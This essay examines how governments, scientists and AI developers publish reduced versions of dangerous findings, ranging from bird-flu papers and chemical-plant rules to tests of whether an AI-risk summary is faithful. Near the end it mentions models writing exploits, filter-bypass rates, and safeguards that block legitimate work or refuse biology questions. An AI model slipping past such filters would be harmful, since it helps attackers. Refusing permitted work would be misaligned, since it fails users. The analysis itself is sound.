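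Publication was already rare. Government Executive's *Intelligence File Keeping Secrets* (2008) reports McConnell as saying that the government had released only a handful of key judgments from hundreds of estimates. Three of those releases, two about Iraq and one about terrorism, came in 2007 before the one on Iran, according to Dawn's *US intelligence discontinues publication of reports*.

The policy could not bind the president, who can declassify an estimate even if the director objects. Releases therefore tend to come when an estimate is already at the centre of a political fight, which is a particularly bad time to give readers a few pages without context. The public also sees a very unrepresentative sample of the agencies' work.

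Those involved drew different lessons from the Iran case. Treverton recommends that writers assume their key judgments will become public and include enough context for an outsider. McConnell came to agree about the context but still wanted the judgments to stay secret. In a later article, *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE*, Fingar accepted that Bush had been obliged to tell the world about the changed assessment, but thought the personal attacks on analysts afterwards strengthened the case for delaying most releases. Treverton's advice seems safer, because adding a paragraph of background takes little effort even if the text stays secret, and if it leaks or a president publishes it, officials don't have to choose between confusing readers and rewriting the judgments.

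No public document shows that a later director has withdrawn the 2007 policy. The policy may still apply, because the director's office, ODNI, has a general rule that older policy memos stay in force until someone rescinds or replaces them.

The public now gets its most regular account of the agencies' views from the annual threat assessment, which a 2020 law requires. Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, presented ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) to the Senate on 18 March. It is written as an unclassified report from the start, so nobody has to convert a secret text in a hurry, and a president can't easily choose to publish it only in convenient years. But it covers subjects from drug trafficking to space weapons, with short sections on AI and quantum computing, and can't examine any one question as closely as an NIE does.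 The 2026 edition used information available up to 14 March. The AI companies told the government about their progress against encryption that summer, so the next annual assessment would be the first that could mention it.

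## How have science and industry split dangerous findings?

Intelligence estimates are secret until someone decides to publish them, whereas scientists usually expect to publish their methods so that others can check them. People who live near a factory also expect to find out what an accident there could do to them. To keep such information from the public, officials have to create a restricted tier and decide who belongs in it. American officials tried this with bird flu research, nuclear waste and chemical plants, and had difficulties each time. The British government instead began with a classified assessment of national emergencies and gradually published more of it.

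### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. They had made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Health officials needed the result because nobody had known whether the virus could become transmissible between mammals, but the details could also help somebody make a dangerous virus.

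The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, what the journals should print. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that eight members received the manuscripts by courier, with orders to destroy them after review. After weeks of discussion, the full board recommended on 21 November that the journals publish the conclusions, but that only approved scientists and health officials receive the methods and data. The board had never recommended such a restriction before.

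The members were unanimous. In a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), they explained that the basic result would alert the world to a threat it could prepare for, while the details might help someone create a similar virus. This division was sensible, but it depended on a secure system for sharing the details, and none existed. In December, officials passed the advice to the authors and journals as a non-binding request and said they were working on such a system.

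Attempts to build a system for sharing the restricted work with selected foreign scientists failed. One obstacle was export-control law, which limits the international transfer of information that could be used for weapons. GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that basic research is normally exempt, but only if the researchers share their results openly. When the two bird flu teams reluctantly agreed to limit distribution, they lost the exemption and could no longer freely discuss the details with colleagues abroad.

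Redaction also caused diplomatic problems. In 2011, after years of negotiation, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) had agreed on a framework under which countries share flu viruses and receive some of the benefits of the research. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, took the decision to redact to mean that findings would be withheld from them. Freedom-of-information laws abroad were another difficulty, since a foreign agency that received the details might have had to release them.

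In February 2012 the WHO brought 22 participants to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions of the two papers under strict security. They considered who would qualify for access, which organisation would decide, and whether hundreds of scattered laboratories could keep the details secret. Some thought that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what had been removed. The group concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these papers because health officials urgently needed the information.

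The American board met again on 29 and 30 March. The organisers needed export licences from both governments so that foreign experts at the meeting could read the revised manuscripts, on paper copies that they had to return. According to Michael Imperiale, a member of the board, officials said that it would not be possible to share the details with only some people. The board could therefore recommend only full publication or none.

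The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. In the board's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority said the revised papers did not appear to enable misuse in the near term and could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would still immediately and directly help an attacker. Both groups said the government urgently needed a way to share such findings selectively.

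It is unclear how far the board changed its mind about the danger. The authors had supplied new information, including that the viruses were not necessarily lethal to the ferrets. But Paul Keim, the acting chair, and several other members said afterwards that they would still have preferred publication with controlled access to some of the data. Some of those who voted for full publication may therefore have wanted controlled access, which officials could not offer.

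Michael Osterholm, a board member, also criticised the procedure, writing that the presentations in March had been one-sided and designed to favour publication. The National Institutes of Health had funded the research, managed the board and funded some of the scientists on it. Imperiale admitted that the risk of offending a funder had crossed his mind, but said he had followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who led the institute concerned, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous".

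The US government accepted the board's new advice on 20 April (Akst, *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't*). Dutch export controls still held up Fouchier's paper, but both papers had appeared in full by the end of June (CIDRAP, *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*). The dispute delayed publication by months, and the approved scientists never received the restricted version meant for them.

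### The spent-fuel study

Used fuel from nuclear power stations must cool in pools of water for about five years before workers can move it to dry casks. After the attacks of September 2001, analysts disagreed publicly about whether terrorists could drain a crowded pool and set the fuel on fire. Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to settle the matter. From the start, it requested both a classified report within six months and an unclassified public summary.

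The committee delivered the classified report in July 2004. The public version took until April 2005, because the Academies and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission disagreed over what was safe to release. The commission was in an awkward position, because it had paid for the study, regulated the power stations whose risks the committee was examining, and reviewed the drafts for sensitive information.

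On 14 March 2005 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2005) told legislators that the drafts it had seen were "inappropriate for public release". With the same letter it sent its own report, which had no classified marking and disputed parts of the study. The commission called some of the committee's attack scenarios unreasonable and said that some recommendations lacked a sound technical basis, citing the finding that moving fuel out of the pools earlier "would be prudent".

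For about three weeks, the public could read the commission's criticism but not the study. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the study's director called the criticism "an incomplete and less-than-accurate characterisation" of the findings. Readers could check this once the public version came out on 6 April. In the National Academies' *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006), the committee says that, depending on analyses of individual plants, the commission "might determine" that moving fuel earlier would be prudent at some plants. The commission had left out both conditions, which made the finding sound much more sweeping and easier to reject.

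The public version itself was good. Louis Lanzerotti, who chaired the committee, said it contained every finding and recommendation in the classified report. Readers learned that an attack that drained a pool might start a fire and release large quantities of radioactive material. They also learned of two possible remedies, rearranging the fuel to spread the heat and installing water sprays that would work even in a damaged building. The text refers readers to the classified report where it omits the analysis of particular attacks, so they know what kind of evidence they lack.

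It is less clear what the months of argument achieved. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told a member of Congress in May that the published text had "the vast majority" of the information in the draft it had reviewed. The commission may still have been right to object, since a few sentences can contain the most dangerous detail. Ed Markey, a member of Congress, called the objections unreasonable in his office's *NRC Permits Release of Security Study on Nuclear Spent Fuel* (2005). Outsiders could not tell whether he or the commission was right without seeing the draft.

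The committee's most useful finding about secrecy was that restricted information did not always reach the people working on the problem. Power companies would have to carry out any repairs, but they complained that information flowed mainly from them to the commission. Sandia, a national laboratory, was studying aircraft impacts for the commission, while the research organisation EPRI was doing similar work for the industry. EPRI's analysts could not see Sandia's results, including physical tests that would have helped them check their models. When they finished, the commission declared their work "safeguards information", a category of protected nuclear security material, and some of the analysts then lost access to their own results.

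Safeguards information doesn't require a security clearance, but the reader must be of good character and have a need to know, and the commission decides who qualifies. Although Congress had ordered the study, the committee also found it difficult or impossible to obtain information such as the "design basis threat", the attack that a plant's defences must be able to withstand.

The committee concluded that security restrictions were slowing efforts to make the fuel safer. It proposed telling the public, in general terms, which kinds of threat were under study and what steps were being taken. Companies would also learn about specific weaknesses and possible repairs, but not how to carry out an attack. A plant manager installing a water spray needs to know which pool it is for, but probably not which explosive the analysts had in mind.

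### Worst-case accidents at chemical plants

In 1990 Congress ordered plants that handle large quantities of very dangerous chemicals to work out what a major accident could do to their neighbours. The companies had to put the results in a risk management plan that the public could read. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) hoped that informed residents would press companies to become safer. The rule covered more than 15,000 plants, and the agency designed an electronic form so that it could put all the plans on the internet.

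The FBI objected that posting the plans online with their accident scenarios would let anyone in the world search anonymously for the American plant whose destruction would do the most harm. The EPA posted the plans without the scenarios, but people could still request the full electronic files under the Freedom of Information Act. In August 1999 Congress exempted the scenarios from that act for at least a year and told the president to write a permanent rule after weighing the danger of terrorism against the safety benefits of disclosure.

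The Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000) describes the two assessments. The first found that posting certain details on the internet would increase the risk of an attack. The second found that disclosure would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents significantly. It relied on evidence from an older public register of toxic emissions, where plants that the press had named as the worst polluters cut their emissions more than others did. Some critics replied that economic incentives and other regulations explained most of those cuts, and that routine emissions were a poor guide to hypothetical accidents. Neither assessment quantified its conclusion, so officials had no common scale for comparing them.

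The agencies chose a compromise that is still in force. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000) gives people several ways to learn about a plant:

- At least 50 federal reading rooms let anyone with official photo identification read the scenarios for up to ten plants a month, anywhere in the country. Visitors may take notes but may not copy or remove the pages.
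- People who prove where they live or work can also read the files on every plant that might affect that area.
- An online tool tells users whether an address might lie in the danger zone of at least one plant.
- The public internet database includes less sensitive details, such as the assumed wind speed and the safety systems that the company took into account.

Officials can get the scenarios electronically for their work, but they may face criminal penalties for giving the files to the public. They can share the results in another format, so a fire chief could tell a resident how far a toxic cloud might travel, but could not email the company's pages containing that estimate.

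The rule serves a worried neighbour much better than a journalist or campaigner who wants to compare plants. At ten files a month, one person would need 125 years to read the files on about 15,000 plants. Approved researchers can receive more, but they may not publish the files or a national ranking of the plants. These limits prevent an attacker from compiling a list of the best targets, but they also prevent the kind of public comparison that, by the government's own assessment, had encouraged polluters to improve.

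Hardly anyone uses the reading rooms now. EPA's 2006 *Statement Supporting the Renewal of Information Collection* projected about 1,720 visitors to the federal rooms over three years. EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* reports 36 visits from 2022 to 2024. None of the state and local agencies EPA contacted for an earlier review had recorded any visits.

The low number of visits could have causes other than indifference. Most rooms require an appointment, and many residents have probably never heard of them. The EPA also thinks a "Right to Know" website has made visits largely unnecessary. But the agencies knew in 2000 that easy access affects how much people use information, and they chose a system that requires people to travel to a room, have their identity checked and take notes by hand.

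Disputes over access to the plans have continued. In March 2024 the EPA launched a separate online tool with information about the plants, but removed it by April 2025, according to the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters' *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025). The agency has since proposed changing its rules for these plants, partly on security grounds. EDGI (2026), a group that monitors environmental data, objected that removing the tool had made it harder for the public to comment on the proposal.

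### The UK National Risk Register

The British government regularly assesses the emergencies the country might face, from floods and pandemics to terrorist attacks. The full assessment, now called the National Security Risk Assessment, is classified. Since 2008 the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government departments, has also published a reduced version called the National Risk Register. Officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk and chart it by likelihood and impact.

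In December 2021 a House of Lords committee criticised the system's secrecy and wanted the government to publish the contents of the classified assessment unless this would directly endanger national security. A year later the government promised to share more, and in August 2023 it published a register that followed the classified document much more closely. The new edition covered 89 risks and gave more detail about the scenarios and what responders would need to be able to do. The government said it would now withhold information only for reasons such as national security or commercial sensitivity.

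The government's main reason was that companies, charities and local organisations run many of the services people depend on in an emergency, and they can't prepare properly for a scenario they aren't allowed to read. The 2023 register was written largely for them. A hospital manager can use it to check how long a power cut to plan for, without knowing how an attacker might cause one. The entries on deliberate attacks are still vaguer than those on natural disasters. For instance, the register divides chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks into smaller, medium and larger ones and says little about the methods.

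Publication does not guarantee that anyone will correct a mistake. In the 2017 register, officials estimated that an outbreak of a new infectious disease might kill up to 100 people, and treated pandemic flu as a separate and far deadlier risk. The official Covid-19 inquiry found in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic and that its planners had needed more outside challenge. The figure of 100 had been public for years before Covid-19, but the register gave little of the reasoning behind it, so readers would have found it hard to dispute.

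### The four cases compared

| Case | Who decided what to publish | Who could appeal | Did the restricted channel work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu papers | The journals and authors, on government advice; export-control officials could also block release | No formal appeal; the government asked its board to reconsider | No, officials never built it |
| Spent-fuel study | The National Academies, after review by the regulator | No neutral referee; the two sides negotiated, and members of Congress applied pressure | Partly; Congress got the full report, but companies lacked information they needed |
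| Chemical plants | Congress set the limits, and two agencies wrote the rule | The public could comment on the draft, and courts could review the rule | It works for officials, but the public hardly uses the reading rooms |
| UK risk register | The government | People can request more under freedom-of-information law and appeal a refusal, but national security exemptions apply | Departments use the full assessment, but the inquiry found too little outside challenge |

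In the three American cases, the main problem was that people who needed the information couldn't get it. There is no sign that the dangerous details leaked from the restricted tier, and the strict limits may be the reason. But officials had planned much more carefully for keeping attackers out than for giving access to flu laboratories, power companies and residents. The encryption weaknesses of 2026 present a similar problem, because Cloudflare received a briefing but most of the organisations that have to replace their encryption did not.

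Appeals were weakest where one body had several roles. The National Institutes of Health funded the flu research and ran the board that judged it, and the nuclear regulator reviewed a study that criticised its own work. Neither arrangement proves bad faith, but an author who thought a restriction was unjustified had no independent body to appeal to. The Academies could at least write their own public version that kept all their findings, which the agencies that disagreed with the Iraq white paper could not do.

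The chemical-plant rule had the fairest procedure. Congress made officials consider both the benefits and the dangers of disclosure, and they published their reasons and answered objections before the rule took effect. Yet the resulting reading rooms receive about one visitor a month. The fair procedure was not enough because nobody had to change the rule when so few people used the rooms.

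## What makes a public summary faithful?

Officials in the disputes over flu papers, spent fuel and chemical plants argued about how much to publish, but had no agreed way to tell whether a reduced version was good enough. Courts have a way to tell, because judges sometimes have to decide whether a person can get a fair hearing with only a summary of secret evidence. Intelligence agencies also have written rules for the reduced versions they release more widely. None of these rules covers a company's summary of an AI risk, but together they suggest how to judge one.

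### Substitutes for secret evidence in American trials

A defendant in a US criminal case may be entitled to classified documents that would help the defence. Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980 because some defendants were threatening to reveal secrets in court unless prosecutors dropped the charges. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* (2016) explains that, under the Act, prosecutors can ask the judge to accept a redacted document, a summary, or a statement admitting the facts that the secret material would tend to prove. For evidence at trial, the judge may accept the substitute only if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the original would.

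The judge has to consider what a defence lawyer could do with the summary and with the original, not just how similar they look. The summary doesn't have to be exactly equivalent, and the defendant may lose a minor tactical advantage. But if the judge rejects it and the Attorney General still refuses to release the original, the judge can strike testimony, decide the disputed issue against the government or dismiss the charges. Prosecutors therefore risk losing the case if they write an unfair summary.

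In *United States v. Sedaghaty* (2013), the Ninth Circuit rejected the government's summary of classified information. Pete Seda, who led a Muslim prayer house in Oregon, was on trial for tax fraud. Prosecutors said he had hidden a donation meant for fighters in Chechnya, while Seda said he believed it was for humanitarian relief. The classified information partly supported him. In their summary, prosecutors wrote that the government had "obtained information" that a charity worker passed the money to a representative of a man linked to the fighters, and that the worker "has claimed" it was for needy families.

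The judges objected that this wording made the incriminating half sound like fact and the helpful half like an excuse. They were more troubled that prosecutors had left out other information that would have helped Seda. They thought the prosecutors had "tunnel vision" about which issues were relevant, but saw no sign of bad faith.

The case also shows why the American test is hard to apply. Seda's lawyers had to object to a summary of documents they had never seen, and the appeals judges, who had seen them, could not say publicly what was missing. The Ninth Circuit called the trial judge's review of the classified material meticulous, yet he had approved the summary. People who know the full story may find it hard to notice what a summary fails to tell readers who don't know it.

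### The British minimum

Under a 2005 British law, the Home Secretary could severely restrict the liberty of people reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. The evidence was often secret, and the suspect's own lawyers could not see it. A "special advocate" could read it and challenge it in a closed hearing, but after reading it needed the court's permission to speak to the suspect again.

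In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), usually called AF (No 3), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set a minimum for disclosure. Following a European ruling, the judges held that suspects must know enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions. The government could still withhold its sources and much of the detailed evidence. But if it disclosed only general assertions and relied on secret evidence for the decisive part of its case, the hearing was unfair, however strong that evidence was.

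A suspect who is told only that he is involved in terrorism can do little more than deny it. If he is told that he attended a training camp in a particular place between particular dates, he may be able to prove he was at work in another country. The special advocate can look for contradictions in the secret evidence but can't produce an alibi that only the suspect knows about.

The judges disagreed about whether this rule was wise. Lord Hoffmann had argued in an earlier case that special advocates gave suspects enough protection, and that the government should not have to choose between exposing secrets and giving up an order it thought necessary. Lord Phillips, who gave the leading opinion in AF, accepted that in some cases nothing the suspect could say would change the result. He still saw good reasons for the rule, because judges cannot reliably tell those cases from ones with an innocent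 explanation, and because the public needs to see that justice is done rather than take it on trust.

It soon proved hard to separate an allegation from the evidence for it. Four months later, in the High Court case *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AS* (2009), the government argued that a suspect who denied attending a training camp did not need to know when he was supposed to have been there. Mr Justice Collins disagreed, because even a date as vague as a season of a particular year might let the man show that he was somewhere else. Collins also thought suspects would generally need to know who their alleged terrorist associates were. Such details can expose an informant, but a judge can only make the government choose between disclosing them and no longer relying on them.

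Outsiders can correct a claim in an AI company's public summary only if the claim is specific enough to dispute. Nobody can contradict a developer's announcement that its model has "concerning biological capabilities". But if the developer says that novices with the model did better at a laboratory exercise than novices with a search engine, another group can run a similar trial and report a different result.

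### Rules for intelligence summaries

US intelligence agencies often write a "tearline", a part of a secret report that they can detach and share more widely. ODNI's 2012 directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination* requires agencies to give the substance of the report without identifying sensitive sources or methods, and to keep the facts and judgments consistent with the original. For certain unevaluated threat reports, they must also label the source "potentially credible" or "undetermined". If they later change their view of a source, they must tell the people who received the tearline.

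A later directive, ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), is the closest existing rule to a test of fidelity. When an agency removes secrets from a report, the facts, judgments, confidence levels and language about probability in the new version "must be congruent" with those in the secret one. The 2002 white paper on Iraq would have failed this test because it left out caveats.

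ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts to express likelihood on a fixed scale, on which "likely" and "probably" mean 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. They must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, which the agencies had done in the 2007 Iran estimate. They must also tell readers about significant differences in judgment, such as those between two agencies.

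These rules have not ended the confusion over confidence levels. The National Intelligence University, using evidence up to 2019, found that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most reports. Readers learn very little from a label used that often, so it helps to also give the reason for it, such as a small sample or a single source. Stating confidence and likelihood in separate sentences also makes it easy for a hurried editor to cut the confidence sentence and leave only the prediction.

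The tearline rules leave some gaps. National Intelligence Estimates are exempt from the requirement to issue certain threat reports with tearlines. If an agency refuses a request for a tearline, the appeal goes to the head of the same agency and then, if necessary, to the Director of National Intelligence. A tearline can also mislead by omission, even if everything it includes is consistent with the original.

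*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting tests of AI models' dangerous chemical and biological abilities. Under the checklist, developers should report the number of test questions, the uncertainty in the scores, a comparison with human performance and which safeguards were active. They should also say what evidence would disprove their conclusion and describe any notable disagreement about the results. They can leave out hazardous details if an independent body, such as a government safety institute, reads them and adds a statement to the report.

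McCaslin and colleagues designed this version of the checklist for sets of test questions, and warn that it is not sufficient for trials with human participants. It also covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could satisfy every item and still draw a bad conclusion. But completing it takes little extra work, since many of the criteria need only a few sentences.

### A test for AI risk summaries

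To apply these standards to any summary of an AI risk, we can ask whether a careful reader of the summary would reach the same conclusion, with the same confidence, and choose the same action as a reader of the full text.

The part about action comes from the American trial rule, which compares what people can do with each version, and the part about confidence comes from the intelligence directives. AF adds a minimum that applies even when the developer is sure of its secret evidence, because readers need a claim specific enough to dispute.

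The comparison should cover only actions a public reader could take. A legislator can't repair a faulty filter, as an engineer with the full report could, so the legislator loses nothing by not knowing which prompts got past it. The encryption statements of December 2026 fail the test because system owners could not tell which algorithms to replace first, though the officials may still have been right to withhold the names. The test measures how much readers lose, and someone must then decide whether security justifies that loss. If it does, the author should at least say which decisions the summary can't support.

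People who read the full text may also disagree with one another, and a faithful summary should produce roughly the same range of opinions. If experts with the full report split four to two over whether a risk is low, but everyone who reads the summary is sure it is low, the summary has failed, even if the risk does turn out to be low. A summary can be faithful and still be wrong if the full text is wrong, as the Iraq estimate was about chemical weapons.

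A developer could test a summary before publication by giving it to ten employees who know nothing about the finding, and giving the full report to ten others with similar backgrounds. Each would write down a conclusion, a probability, and what they would do as, say, a legislator or a laboratory supplier. Groups of ten would reveal only large differences, but those are the most important to fix. The readers should be new to the material, since the approved summary in Seda's case suggests that careful people who know the secret can miss a slant.

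### How summaries fail

The result of a single trial can easily support opposite headlines. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of difficult procedures. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use leading AI models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of procedures, compared with five of the 76 without it.

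Summarising this as "AI did not help novices" would be falsely reassuring. The trial had only nine successes in total, and the 95% interval for the ratio of the success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled a novice's chances without the trial detecting it. Authors often mistake "no significant difference" for "no difference".

Hong and colleagues estimated that AI gave novices a 1.4-fold improvement in success on a typical task, but the estimate came from an analysis they devised after the trial, and its interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62. A summary that left out those facts and said only that AI makes novices 40% more likely to succeed would exaggerate the danger. Exaggeration leads readers to spend money on the wrong precautions and gives them less reason to believe the next warning, though some authors may consider it safer than understatement. The researchers avoided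 both errors in their abstract, where they reported no substantial increase in completed procedures and a modest overall benefit.

One study has "mid-2025" in its title. If a summary published in December 2026 left out that date, readers would assume the result applied to current models. Leaving out a caveat like this can reverse a study's practical lesson, even if the summary reports every number correctly.

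Missing denominators are just as common. "Three dangerous answers" could mean three out of ten or three out of ten thousand. Even a correct total can mislead. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had 57 novice participants, but only 10 did the written and multiple-choice tasks. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks. A summary that gave only the total would make the sample for the written tasks look nearly six times as large as it was. A summary should also mention that the tasks were computer-based, so the results are little evidence of anyone's skill with laboratory equipment.

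Omitting dissent from a summary does the most damage when the dissenters know the subject best, as the Department of Energy did on Iraq's aluminium tubes. Including a vote count helps only a little, because readers also need to know what kind of expertise each side had and why they disagreed.

Finally, an author can publish versions that contradict each other, or seem to, like the two government statements of 2 December 2026. The author should state in each version who it is for and how it relates to the other.

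### One trial, two summaries

Suppose a developer gives 120 people without laboratory training five days to complete a harmless exercise that needs some of the same skills as dangerous work. Of the 60 who use its new model with the safeguards off, 15 (25%) succeed. Of the 60 with only the internet, 9 (15%) do. The gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 24. In a separate test, the developer's filter blocks 188 of 200 attempts to get dangerous help.

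Six reviewers read the full report. Four rate the remaining risk low, with moderate confidence. The other two, the only biosecurity specialists, rate it medium because a real attacker could work for months. All six want a three-month trial, with laboratory suppliers continuing to check their customers in the meantime.

The developer could publish this summary:

> In a controlled trial, our model did not significantly improve untrained people's performance on a demanding biological exercise. Our expert reviewers judge the remaining risk low, and our safeguards are effective.

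A lawyer could defend every phrase, since an interval that includes zero is not statistically significant and most of the reviewers did say "low". But the developer could have published this instead:

> We gave 120 people without laboratory training five days to complete a harmless biological exercise. Of the 60 who used our model with its safeguards switched off, 15 succeeded, compared with 9 of the 60 who had only the internet. We estimate that the model raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, but the result is compatible with anything from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 24 (95% interval). In a separate test, our filter stopped 188 of 200 attempts to get dangerous help. Four of our six reviewers think the remaining risk is low, with moderate confidence because the trial was small and short. The other two, our only biosecurity specialists, think the risk is medium because an attacker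 could work for months. We will publish the result of a three-month trial by June 2027. Until then, laboratory suppliers should keep their current checks on customers. We have withheld the exercise, the transcripts and the requests that got past the filter. A government safety institute has read them and agrees that they would not change these conclusions.

| Bad summary | Good summary | Failure corrected |
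|---|---|---|
| "Did not significantly improve" | 15 of 60 against 9 of 60 | Missing denominators |
| No estimate or interval | A rise of 10 points, within a range from −4 to 24 | False reassurance |
| "A demanding biological exercise" | Harmless exercise, five days, safeguards off | Lost caveats |
| "Our expert reviewers judge the remaining risk low" | Four of six do; both specialists disagree, with their reason | Lost dissent |
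| No confidence level | Moderate, in a separate sentence, with the reason | Lost caveat |
| "Our safeguards are effective" | The filter stopped 188 of 200 attempts | Missing denominator and false reassurance |
| No advice | Suppliers should keep their checks until the longer trial is finished | False reassurance |
| No sign that anything is missing | The kinds of material withheld, and who has read them | Lost caveat |

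A supplier's manager deciding whether to drop expensive customer checks would find no reason in the bad summary to keep them. After reading the good one, the manager would probably keep them until June, as would someone who had read the full report.

The good summary also helps readers recognize other people's exaggerations. A journalist could truthfully write that the model increased novices' success by two-thirds, since 15 is two-thirds more than 9. Readers of the good summary would know that the difference is six people and could be due to chance. The good summary would also be consistent with a statement from the safety institute that the model "may give novices meaningful help", which would seem to contradict the bad summary.

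The good summary is nearly six times as long, though still under 200 words. Its most questionable detail is the filter's score, because an attacker could infer that about one attempt in seventeen gets through and keep trying. The developer might reasonably write "most, but not all" and give the exact figure only to the institute. Readers would be less sure how well the filter works, but they would still know that it sometimes fails, and the supplier would have the same reason to keep its checks.

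## How far should readers trust a summary they cannot check?

Only someone who has read both the public summary and the restricted briefing can tell whether the summary is faithful. Everyone else has to judge the publisher, by asking what it gains from being believed and how likely it would be to publish the same summary if it were untrue. Honest publishers also make mistakes, but even one that knows the exact truth may have reasons to slant its account.

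### The arithmetic of a warning

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

> odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance of this summary if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that an AI lab has found a serious weakness in a common cipher. The lab then publishes an alarming summary. The reader believes the lab would publish one in 90% of cases where the weakness was real and 10% of cases where it wasn't. The summary is therefore nine times as likely if the weakness is real, so the odds become 9 to 4, a probability of 69%.

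Now suppose the lab benefits from alarm and would issue the same summary in 50% of the cases where there is no real weakness. The summary is then only 1.8 times as likely when the weakness is real as when it isn't, so the odds of a real weakness become 1.8 to 4, a probability of 31%. Out of a thousand such cases, 200 would involve real weaknesses, and either lab would issue warnings in 180 of them. In the other 800, the disinterested lab would issue 80 false warnings and the interested one would issue 400.

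Reassuring summaries work the same way. If a reader is 80% sure that a model is safe, and the developer would call it safe 95% of the time when it is and 76% of the time when it isn't, the summary should raise the reader's confidence only to 83%.

Nobody knows these percentages precisely, and AI labs have short track records from which to estimate them. But the calculation shows how a common criticism affects the result. Critics of a warning often say that the sender has a motive to exaggerate, which is a reason to raise the false-alarm rate. Even if that rate were 90%, the reader would only be back at 20%, because a motive to exaggerate makes a warning less informative but isn't evidence that the danger is absent. A 31% chance of danger may be enough to justify a precaution that takes little money or effort.

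### What senders gain

A developer can benefit from saying its model is too dangerous to release, because the claim makes the model sound very capable. In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, the journalist Mathew Ingram compared such warnings to those of the boy who cried wolf, if the boy were also selling shares in "Wolf Inc." Ingram added that the wolf did come in the end, which people who tell the story tend to forget.

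A developer can gain both from looking safe and from looking easy to work with. In September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* described both companies as trying to convince investors that their businesses were sound and governments that their models were not too risky. Anthropic, which was close to filing for a stock market listing, advertised that its updated models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often. OpenAI, which was earlier in the same process, announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and warned that its safeguards might block legitimate work. Axios expected both companies' statements to keep alternating between optimism and caution. Readers therefore can't correct for bias by always discounting a company's claims slightly, because the bias can change direction within weeks.

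Intelligence agencies have different interests. A frightening finding can increase an agency's authority, and the NSA's reported pause request would have given it more control over the labs' research. An agency that breaks foreign codes may also want to hide what it already knew, which is why Soghoian asked whether the NSA had found the encryption weaknesses first. Neither point shows that the December warning was dishonest. If anything, the agency's warning that weaknesses exist is more credible than a similar one from a company selling upgrades, because an agency that benefits from weak foreign encryption loses something by telling everyone to upgrade.

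### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

The best test of these ideas so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it declined to release to the public. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made Anthropic's technical case in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, writing that the model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and could write exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack. In a test on Firefox flaws that left out some of the browser's usual defences, it produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's previous best model had produced two in several hundred attempts. They also said they had found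 thousands of other serious flaws but could not describe them, because software maintainers had not yet fixed over 99% of the flaws the model had found. They conceded that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus quoted an expert who thought Anthropic's announcement "smells overhyped" because outsiders could not evaluate the model or see what role humans had played. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that Mythos's abilities were not new, citing a 2024 study in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known flaws it was given.

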